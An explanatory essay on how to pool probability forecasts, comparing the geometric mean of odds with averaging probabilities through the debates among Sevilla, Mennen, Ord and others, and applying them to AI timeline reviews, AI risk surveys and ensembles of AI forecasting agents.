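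Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, looked for a better way to discount old forecasts. Their method estimates when the crowd's forecasts last shifted, presumably because of news, and gives most of the weight to forecasts made since then. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, it found a probable shift in early August 2017. It gave later forecasts weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones less than 0.25. Across 650 Metaculus questions, the method outperformed standard ways of pooling forecasts over time. This result supports Simon_M's point about timing, but because the method produces a weighted median, the result does not show whether it is better to pool odds or probabilities.

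Tests that pool forecasts from AI models have not settled that choice either. In *ForecastBench* (2024), two versions of the geometric mean both had a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.197 for the median, a difference well within the margin of error of about 0.023. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) pooled pairs of weaker models with learned weights, and found a successful pair in 11 groups of models when averaging probabilities and in 8 when averaging log odds.

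Metaculus still uses a median for its Community Prediction. According to its *FAQ*, it takes each person's latest forecast, weights the forecasts by recency, and excludes bots by default. The aim is a number that responds to big changes in opinion but is fairly insensitive to outliers. In November 2024, Metaculus retired the more elaborate Metaculus Prediction, which had a Brier score of 0.107 on questions that resolved in 2021, barely better than the Community Prediction's 0.108. Metaculus now also withdraws a forecast by default if its author has not updated or reaffirmed it within 10% of the question's lifetime. This removes many of the old forecasts that made recency weights so valuable in Simon_M's test.

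## When is it better to average the probabilities?

Sevilla's critics mostly replied in the comments on his September post. Several accepted the geometric mean of odds for ordinary forecasts but described situations where it goes wrong. Mennen rejected it altogether and argued in *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) that anyone who wants a quick rule should average the probabilities.

### When exactly one estimate is right

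Suppose two models put the chance of an event at 10% and 1%. You know that one of them is correct, but you have no idea which. The law of total probability then gives the answer:

P(event) = P(first model is correct) × 10% + P(second model is correct) × 1%

If each model has a 50% chance of being the correct one, the probability of the event is 5.5%, the ordinary average. In 2,000 such situations, the first model would be correct in about 1,000, and the event would happen in about 100 of those. The second model would be correct in the other 1,000, and the event would happen in about 10 of those, for a total of about 110. The geometric mean of odds is 3.2%, which would mean only about 65 events. If one model is more likely to be correct, it gets more weight, but the answer is still an average of probabilities.

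Ben Snodin, who gave Sevilla feedback on the post, was the first to point this out to him. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who otherwise favoured the geometric mean of odds, made the same point in the comments, and Sevilla accepted it. Sevilla gave the example of two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one assuming it will come from transformer-like methods (the kind behind today's language models) and the other assuming it will come from emulated minds. The two assumptions can't both be true, so the forecasts should be averaged, with each weighted by the probability of its assumption.

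A commenter, Linch, imagined three equally trusted sources who put the risk of an organisation shutting down for a particular reason at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. Averaging the probabilities gives 3.4%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.1%. A risk of 0.1% may be too small to be worth investigating, even though one of the three sources puts it at 10%.

### Ord's decision example

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that averaging the probabilities is often better when the pooled number will be used to make a decision. His example is a choice between a guaranteed 10 and a gamble that pays either 500 or nothing. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%.

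| Pooling method | Chance of winning | Expected value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 5.05% | 25.25 | The gamble |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | 5.2 | The certain 10 |

Ord thought the gamble was the right choice. He then lowered the second expert's estimate to 0.0000001%. The average is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%. Even with a prize of 500,000, the gamble would be worth only about 5.3, so someone using the geometric mean would still take the certain 10. Ord found this crazy, since one of the two experts gives a 10% chance of winning a fortune.

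He explained that he was treating the true probability as equally likely to be either estimate, which makes his example a case of rival models. Sevilla replied that averaging is right when experts reason from incompatible assumptions and ignore each other's arguments. He still preferred the geometric mean for all-considered forecasts, meaning overall judgements that already account for the evidence and models a person knows. His slogan was to use the average for hedgehogs, who reason from one big idea, and the geometric mean for foxes, who draw on many. He admitted that he had given "a poor argument" for using the geometric mean with foxes, and that the exchange had left him less confident.

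Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, later gave his intuition some theoretical support. They compared pooling with the full Bayesian response to other people's opinions, which treats each opinion as evidence and updates on it. When everyone starts from the same prior, averaging can match that response only in trivial cases, while geometric pooling can match it in non-trivial ones under certain assumptions. People who share a prior and then see different evidence are more like a group of forecasters than a set of rival models.

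Ord also gave an example that counts against averaging the probabilities. Two experts put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, and we want to know how long it will last. The average of 5.05% implies an expected lifespan of 19.8 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 96. Ord thought it better still to calculate the lifespan under each estimate, 10 years and 1,000 years, and average those to get 505. He concluded that the best way to pool forecasts depends on what the result is for. Sevilla disagreed. He thought the best estimate of a probability should be the same whatever decision it is used for, and that the spread of the forecasts matters mainly for deciding whether to gather more information.

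I think Sevilla is right about this, because Ord's assumption that one of the estimates is correct supports both a 5.05% chance of failure in the first year and an expected lifetime of 505 years. As Mennen pointed out, each year that the institution survives is evidence for the lower estimate. The chance of failure in the following year falls to 2.7% after ten years and 0.15% after fifty. The figure of 19.8 years would be correct only if the risk stayed at 5.05% every year.

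### How far to trust an extreme forecast

Nuño Sempere objected to the extreme numbers in another of Ord's examples. Ord imagined two surveyors who put the chance that a holiday rental will collapse tonight at 50% and 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 3 million, which sounds safe, but Ord said you shouldn't stay there. Sempere replied that calibrated experts would almost never disagree that much unless one of them had decisive information, like someone who has already seen how a coin landed. If the second surveyor were willing to bet heavily at those odds, Sempere would give that forecast a lot of weight. He conceded that averaging the probabilities might be safer with randomly chosen experts, who can be catastrophically wrong.

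Ord answered that scientific experts often do give such numbers, because they build a model, calculate a probability of one in a trillion, and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. One reply suggested interviewing the experts, showing the transcripts to skilled forecasters, and pooling the forecasters' probabilities instead. Another commenter pointed out that the average in the surveyor example, 25%, is also absurd for a building that people are renting out. Neither pooling method helps there, and a better starting point is how often such buildings collapse.

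More generally, Mennen pointed out that probabilities stay between 0 and 1, while log odds have no limits. In a group of ten, one person can move the average probability by at most 10 percentage points, but can move the average log odds as far as they like. If nine people say 10% and the tenth says 0.0000001%, the average is 9.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. A low enough tenth forecast would bring the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero.

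The average has the opposite weakness when most forecasts are tiny. A commenter on Mennen's post imagined nine people putting the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth putting it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a good buy. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter used the same ten numbers for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The outlier is the one to believe in this case, so the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether an outlier should be trusted.

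Sevilla favors a pooling method that is sensitive to extreme forecasts because he assumes that they usually reflect stronger evidence. Mennen gave a counterexample with 20 coin flips. One expert gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while another gives a particular sequence 10%. The second expert's forecast is less extreme, but only that expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin.

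The assumption is more reasonable when forecasts start near 50% and move away from it as people learn more. A commenter on Mennen's post simulated this with calibrated experts who saw the same developing evidence at different random times. Those who looked later knew more and tended to make more extreme forecasts, and averaging the log odds beat averaging the probabilities across a wide range of settings. Mennen accepted this as a case where the geometric mean does better for good reasons. For rare events such as a building collapse, the starting point is far from 50%, so an estimate of 50% would need much more evidence than an estimate of one in a million.

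### When the forecasts say too little

Both methods give the wrong answer in Ord's next example. Three people, A, B and C, are each dealt one card from a Jack, a Queen and a King, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards and privately tell you the chance that C will win. Both say 50%. Anyone holding the King would have said 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win.

Every kind of average gives 50%. So does extremizing from a baseline of 50%, because the log odds are zero. Before anyone looked, C's chance was one in three, so each forecast of 50% reflects evidence that doubled the odds. Treating A's and B's evidence as independent would double the odds twice, from 1:2 to 2:1, which is still only 67%. Ord concluded that no formula that uses only a list of forecasts can be right in general.

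Mennen gave a more ordinary example, in which two experts gather independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they both started at 50%, the probability given their combined evidence should be 10%. If they both started at 10%, it should be 50%. Averaging the probabilities and taking the geometric mean of the odds both give 25% in each case.

Sevilla said that the card game did not feel like "business as usual", and later pointed to a condition discussed by Neyman that rules it out. Under this condition, called weak substitutes, a piece of information improves the forecast less when you already have more of the others. The card game violates this condition because the second card improves the forecast more than the first. Someone who has seen no cards has an expected squared error of 0.222. Seeing A's card reduces this by 0.056, and then seeing B's card removes the remaining 0.167.

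This condition is too weak to guarantee much. Neyman and Roughgarden constructed an example in which a secret is split among several experts, and a randomly chosen number of them must combine their pieces to learn anything. Each additional expert adds the same value on average, so the condition holds. Yet unless that number is one, each expert's separate forecast is uninformative, and no pooling method can do better than picking an expert at random. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore used the stricter condition behind Sevilla's December extremizing factor. Conditions like these explain why cases such as Ord's card game might be set aside, but they give no reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds to averaging the probabilities.

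### Evidence about the experts

Mennen also argued that external Bayesianity, the property that pooling and updating give the same result in either order, is undesirable for a method that always gives experts equal weight. New evidence about an event is also evidence about the experts, since some of them will have considered that evidence more likely than others did. Giving them equal weight both before and after the evidence arrives ignores that information.

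Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, make the same argument with an example from horse racing. Daniel and Fang are equally expert, but Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in a newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better track record, so his forecast for today's race should count for more.

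Raiffa showed in a 1968 theorem how much the weights must change for the order of averaging and updating not to matter. Each expert's new weight must be proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the evidence. In the earlier example, experts at 10% and 50% saw evidence that triples the odds. Their average came to 56% if they averaged first and 50% if they updated first. The expert at 50% had given the evidence a higher probability than the other expert, by a ratio of 5 to 3. If the updated forecasts of 25% and 75% get weights of 3/8 and 5/8, their average is also 56%.

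Sevilla agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but said that pooling their forecasts provides no such evidence. Mennen replied that he meant the evidence the experts were updating on. He added that if you change the weights in this way while averaging log odds, you lose the property that was supposed to justify using log odds.

Elkin and Pettigrew give a reason to want a method that produces the same result whether one pools or updates first. Suppose a company's board is liable for an injury if its collective probability of that injury was above some threshold. Its liability should not depend on which step an investigator does first. But they conclude that failing this test is not devastating for averaging, and I agree. Mennen's argument removes much of the theoretical support for the geometric mean, but it does not justify always averaging with equal weights.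 Someone who does that also ignores which expert better predicted the evidence.

### Probabilities that don't add up to 100%

The geometric mean of odds has another problem when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose one expert gives three outcomes 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%.

| Method | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
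| Average of probabilities | 45% | 45% | 10% | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds, each outcome separately | 40% | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| Geometric pooling of all three, rescaled | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% | 100% |

Pooling each outcome separately gives probabilities that add up to only 90%. The alternative is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome (28.3%, 28.3% and 10%) and scale all three up by about 1.5 so they add up to 100%. But this gives the third outcome 15%, although both experts said 10%.

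Mennen used a similar example to argue that averaging log odds is never correct. When some commenters suggested rescaling, he replied that the probability of an outcome would then depend on which other questions you had asked. Asking about the alternatives can only raise the probability, and if you know a forecast will rise, you should raise it now.

Elkin and Pettigrew give a simple example in which the result of geometric pooling depends on how the outcomes are divided. Two people both give a 50% chance of no rain, but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If you pool their forecasts for rain and no rain, the chance of no rain stays at 50%. If you pool their forecasts for heavy rain, light rain and no rain, it rises to about 51.5%. With three or more outcomes, weighted averages of the probabilities are the only pooling methods that always preserve agreement about an outcome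 and make its pooled probability depend only on the forecasts of that outcome.

Sevilla at first counted Mennen's example against log odds, but changed his mind in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* (November 2021). He argued that the mistake lies in merging outcomes before pooling. Evidence about three outcomes cannot be summarised as evidence for one against the other two without saying how likely each of those two was to begin with. A commenter illustrated this with a coin that might be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Seeing heads counts against the coin's being fair if the only alternative is a two-headed coin, but proves that it is fair if the only alternative is a two-tailed one. Bayes' rule therefore has the same problem with merged outcomes, so Sevilla saw no reason to count the problem against log odds.

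Mennen replied in the comments that the inconsistency comes from the experts' beliefs about what would happen if the outcome in question doesn't occur. In the table, the experts agree about the third outcome, but if it doesn't happen, one thinks the first outcome is eight times as likely as the second, and the other thinks the reverse. That disagreement affects the third outcome's pooled probability only when all three outcomes are pooled together rather than separately.

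In his rebuttal, Sevilla explains where the inconsistency comes from but leaves open how finely a forecaster should divide the outcomes. That choice may not matter much for a single yes-or-no question. It matters more if you need a set of forecasts that fit together, such as the chances that something will happen in each of the next ten years, and averaging the probabilities has an advantage there.

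Averaging can also make events dependent when every forecaster considers them independent. Suppose two people agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event 80% and the other gives each 20%. The averages are 50% for each event and 34% for both together, but independence would require 25%. Elkin and Pettigrew consider this more serious than the failure of external Bayesianity, because somebody could exploit the group with a set of bets. They add that geometric pooling does not always preserve independence either.

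### Why each score has its own pool

Neyman's comment linking the Brier score to the average and the log score to the geometric mean of odds came from a more general result. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, considered every score that rewards people for reporting their true beliefs. If you are paid according to such a score, your forecast determines how much more you receive if the event happens than if it doesn't. Their method averages this difference across the experts and finds the forecast that would produce the average difference.

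For a forecast of p, the difference is 2p − 1 under the Brier score and the log odds of p under the log score. With experts at 10% and 50%, the calculation looks like this:

| Score | Difference at 10% | Difference at 50% | Average difference | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 30% |
| Log | −2.20 | 0 | −1.10 | 25% |

The Brier score corresponds to the average of the probabilities, and the log score to the geometric mean of odds. The scoring formulas also explain why the two pooling methods respond so differently to forecasts near zero. When a forecast moves from 1% to 0.1%, the gap between its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't changes by only 0.018 under the Brier score, but by 2.3 under the log score.

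The result, which Neyman repeats in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), does not show which pooling method will be more accurate. On Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds beat the average of the probabilities even on the Brier score.

### Sevilla's October 2021 rules

Sevilla's second post turned some of these objections into rules:

- For all-considered forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds.
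- For models with mutually exclusive assumptions, average the probabilities.
- If some outliers are badly calibrated, remove them and use the geometric mean of odds. If you can't remove them, use a method that resists outliers, such as the median.
- If the group's past forecasts were biased towards "yes" or underconfident, consider correcting for that.

He also advised reporting the number of forecasts and their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so readers can see how much the forecasters disagree. He warned against trying several methods and keeping the answer you like best.

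Applying the rules requires information that can't be learned from the forecasts alone. Sevilla said he did not know how to detect outliers, and the lottery and virus examples show why that is difficult. The distinction between models and all-considered forecasts is also unclear. One commenter objected that assumptions can be more or less exclusive, and that human judgements are also a kind of model. Sevilla speculated that the important factor is how far people rely on different information. He expected the geometric mean to work better the more their forecasts combine independent sources.

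People can disagree about whether to average even when the estimates clearly come from rival models. A commenter asked Sevilla how to pool estimates of extinction risk that came from fitting different probability distributions to the same data and ranged over many orders of magnitude. Sevilla favoured the average, because it shows that the main uncertainty is whether extreme disasters are much more likely than most of the distributions imply. He also saw a case for the median and recommended reporting both, but the commenter kept using the median.

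## How has the method been used in forecasts about AI?

In January 2023, Sevilla and his colleagues at Epoch AI published a review of AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Its forecasts are now only of historical interest, but it used both of the main pooling methods in this debate. The team averaged the probabilities from five explicit models and got a median arrival date of 2089. For five judgements by individuals and groups, they used a weighted geometric mean of odds and got a median of 2045.

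### Epoch AI's review of timelines

The team's reasons match Sevilla's October 2021 rules. Each model starts from different assumptions, so the team applied the law of total probability, using each model's weight as a stand-in for the probability that its assumptions are right. For the judgements, which were all-considered forecasts, the team followed what it called "forecasting best practices".

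The weights came from eight members of staff, who estimated how likely each model was to be essentially accurate and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. The team scaled each person's answers to add up to 1, then averaged them. Among the models, half the weight went to Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors", which estimates how much computation AI will need by comparison with brains and evolution. Another 0.28 went to Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which estimate the chance of success in future years from the decades of AI research without success.

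Most of the sources gave probabilities for only a few dates. The team filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with a long right tail, to each source's known points, and then pooled the curves. This step can assign people probabilities they never gave. Holden Karnofsky had given more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The team fitted his curve to only the last two figures, and the curve gives 24% by 2030. Epoch AI warned that it probably misses important aspects of his beliefs.

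The published table is detailed enough to compare the two pooling methods on the judgements. Samotsvety, which has the largest weight, is a group of forecasters with strong track records.

| Judgement | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% |
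| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| Geometric mean of odds, recomputed | | 24% | 57% | 88% |
| Average of probabilities, recomputed | | 24% | 57% | 85% |

The methods agree for 2030 and 2050, so averaging the judgements would have left the median at about 2045. They differ by three percentage points for 2100, mainly because Cotra's 97% is equivalent to odds of 32:1.

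The same calculation for the models gives 29% by 2050 with the average and 24% with the geometric mean of odds. By 2100, both methods give 51%. (Epoch AI's own averages were 27% and 54%, because the fitted curves do not pass exactly through the figures in the table.) Most of the 44-year gap between the two medians therefore comes from the inputs, since the people expected AI much sooner than most of the models did.

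Epoch AI nevertheless warned that the pooled result for the models was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. The median is fragile because the pooled curve rises by only four percentage points between 2089 and 2100, so a small change in probability can move the median by a decade. But for probabilities up to 2100, the weights matter more than the method. One staff member gave bio anchors a weight of 0.14 and another gave it 0.83. The average probability by 2100 is about 33% with the first person's weights and about 68% with the second's.

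The law of total probability also fits these models less well than the review implies, because it requires assumptions that exclude each other and together cover every possibility. One of the five models forecasts when it will be possible to emulate a human brain on a computer, which is only one route to transformative AI. Epoch AI suggested treating that date as an upper bound in case other routes fail. Bio anchors and the semi-informative priors could also both be reasonable, since the first uses detailed evidence about computing and the second deliberately leaves most of it out.

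It is unclear whether Epoch AI has pooled odds in any later publication. Its review of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 instead reported the median answer to each question. Most questions asked for a quantity, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, but four asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of a particular risk. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped the fourth category, persuasion. Three outcomes are far too few to show whether another pooling method would have done better.

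### Samotsvety's forecasts of AI risk

In September 2022, Samotsvety published forecasts by 11 of its members, partly at the request of the FTX Foundation. For each question, the group removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine.

| Question | Pooled forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 45–99.5% |
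| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% |

The first two forecasts assume that no other catastrophe happens first.

Removing the extremes had less effect than you might expect from the wide ranges. In log odds, 3% is −3.5 and 91.5% is +2.4, so these two forecasts partly cancel out. Putting the extremes back would raise the pooled forecast from 25% to about 27% for takeover, and from 38% to about 42% for existential catastrophe.

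The choice of forecasters mattered more. Samotsvety also pooled the forecasts of the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. Their pooled probability of takeover was 14%, although their probability of transformative AI, 86%, was slightly higher than the whole group's.

Sevilla recommends removing badly calibrated outliers. Samotsvety removed the most extreme forecasts regardless of who made them, which is easier but could discard the best-informed member's forecast. For a question about 2100, no track record could show who that member is.

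### The dispute over "Dissolving" AI Risk

The choice of method had a much larger effect in Alex Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at 1.6%. Averaging the same numbers gives about 9.7%.

Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six steps, including alignment proving difficult and a misaligned system gaining enough power to disempower humanity. He asked 42 readers of forums interested in AI risk for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. He then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts by drawing a random respondent's answer separately for each step and multiplying the six together. The 1.6% comes from pooling these products with the geometric mean of odds. Bates linked to Sevilla's case for the method but only weakly preferred it, and he thought the spread of the results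 mattered more than any single number.

When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of several steps, one low probability can make the product tiny, and a high one cannot make up for it. For example, five steps at 60% and one at 10% give 0.8%, and raising one of the 60% steps to 100% only brings this to 1.3%. The geometric mean of odds then gives these tiny products a lot of influence on the pooled forecast.

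In the comments on the essay, critics objected to treating the synthetic forecasts as descriptions of worlds we might live in while pooling them with the geometric mean. About 7.6% of the forecasts put the risk above 35%. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in such a world, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the total risk, which is already more than the pooled estimate of 1.6%. Under that interpretation, only the average is correct, for the same reason as with rival models.

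The argument resumed in September 2023, when the essay won a third prize of $25,000. Schukraft (2023) noted in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries. Zach Stein-Perlman commented that the geometric mean of odds was irrelevant here and that the headline figure should have been 9.7%. Ted Sanders, another entrant, objected that a single answer of 0% would reduce the result to zero. Bates had avoided this by changing answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

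Sevilla replied that the "core problem" was the assumption that people's answers to the different steps are independent, and that the choice of mean was not a major fault. He would have taken each person's total risk and pooled those totals with the geometric mean of odds. He added that anyone who answers 0% is not taking the question seriously and can be ignored, and that forecasters worried about other outliers could limit them to the 5th and 95th percentiles. Sanders then agreed that assuming independence was the greater error.

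An example from the comments on the essay shows why independence matters. Aida gives each of the six steps 10%, and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's total risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the average is 47%. If you build synthetic forecasts by picking one of their answers at random for each step, most contain several of Aida's low numbers, and the average falls to 2.6%. This mixing gives little weight to the possibility that Bjorn is right about every step.

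Bates later calculated the totals without mixing people's answers, which allows a comparison on the real survey:

| Pooling method | Each person's own answers multiplied | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

On these figures, Sevilla was wrong about which choice mattered more. Mixing lowers the average by almost half and the geometric mean by about 30%, while switching from the average to the geometric mean lowers the result by a factor of six or more in either column. The pattern is clear even though missing answers make the columns slightly less comparable.

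However, his proposal looks better if we take a person's total risk to be the figure they gave when asked for it directly. Almost every respondent put the overall risk above 1.6%, and Bates reported that their pooled overall estimate was close to the 18.7% he got by pooling the answers to each step and then multiplying. So the geometric mean of odds produced a very low risk only when Bates applied it to products of six uncertain numbers, which can be far lower than the overall risk people report.

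The result also depended heavily on a few low answers. When a commenter asked about outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### The AI Futures Project's mixture

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, took a different approach in its 2026 timelines update. The group forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the capability required in three ways: from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue.

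Each author gives the three methods weights, and the model combines their forecasts in a weighted mixture. The probability of arrival by any given year is the weighted average of the three methods' probabilities, as in Epoch's pool of models.

Agreement between methods does not make a mixture of them more confident. If three methods each give a 60% chance by some date, so does the mixture, even if they rely on separate evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, and he made his own forecast slightly more confident than the model's. Extremizing makes a similar adjustment by formula. Another author lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% to account for factors the model might have missed. The authors publish separate forecasts, so they do not have to choose a method for pooling them.

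### Pooling forecasts made by AI

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and their developers also have to choose how to pool them. Running a language model several times on one question can give quite different probabilities, because each run may find different news articles or start from a different base rate.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents search the news independently and each give a probability. The researchers compared ways of combining the ten on a set of questions from ForecastBench, with these Brier scores:

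| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Average of log odds, extremized by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Average of probabilities, extremized by √3 | 0.1076 |

Pooling clearly helped, but the three simple pools scored almost the same. A language model that read all ten forecasts and their reasoning before giving its own scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, and tended to overemphasize outliers. A supervisor that ran new searches to settle the agents' disagreements did better, at 0.1125. The system used the supervisor's answer only when the supervisor was highly confident in the change, and otherwise used the average.

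Extremizing made a bigger difference than any of these choices. The factor of √3 (about 1.73) comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's formula, and Alur and colleagues fixed it in advance to avoid overfitting. The last two rows of the table use the same factor and differ only in what they pool. Averaging probabilities scored better by 0.0009, which is too small a gap to mean much. The researchers did not report a score for the plain geometric mean of odds.

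They also showed how extremizing relates to Platt scaling, a standard way of recalibrating the output of machine-learning models. Platt scaling adjusts a forecast with two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new log odds = *a* × old log odds + *b*

Platt scaling the geometric mean of odds with *b* set to zero and *a* above 1 is the same as extremizing the average of the log odds from a baseline of 50%.

The second number, *b*, moves all forecasts towards "yes" or all towards "no", so it can correct a general bias. It can also represent a baseline other than 50%, because extremizing by a factor *d* from some baseline is Platt scaling with *a* = *d* and *b* = (1 − *d*) × the baseline's log odds. Sevilla's best-scoring version on Metaculus used a factor of about 1.73 and a 36% baseline, which gives a *b* of about 0.42.

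Fitting the numbers to data helped little. Platt scaling scored 0.1071 when the researchers fitted it to other questions in the same set, barely better than the fixed factor. It scored worse, at 0.1104, when they fitted it to a different collection of questions. This supports Simon_M's warning that a factor may work on one set of forecasts but not on another.

Here, the reason for extremizing is that the model hedges, giving probabilities less extreme than its evidence supports. The usual argument for human crowds, that each person knows something the others don't, applies less to ten runs of one model, which share most of their information. In one case, the model was asked whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. Its reasoning cited the 14 years the record had stood, which implied a chance above 99% that it would survive any given week. The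 model then allowed for unknown risks and answered 97%. Extremizing by √3 turns 97% into 99.8%.

The same adjustment also improved human forecasts. The median forecast of superforecasters, who were chosen for their exceptional records, scored 0.1110 on these questions before adjustment. The factor that would have improved it most was 1.72, almost exactly √3, although the researchers found this only after the outcomes were known.

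Metaculus reached similar conclusions about pooling and recalibration in a 2026 review of its tournaments for forecasting bots. In autumn 2025, 86% of the prize-winning bots combined several forecasts for each question. Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots from earlier tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Among the winners, bots that set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts also tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, but such limits are sensible when extremizing, since a 99.9% forecast on one misread question can cancel the gains from many good forecasts.

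Metaculus's professional forecasters led the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons that the review covered, most recently by 20 points per question in spring 2025. But Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie.
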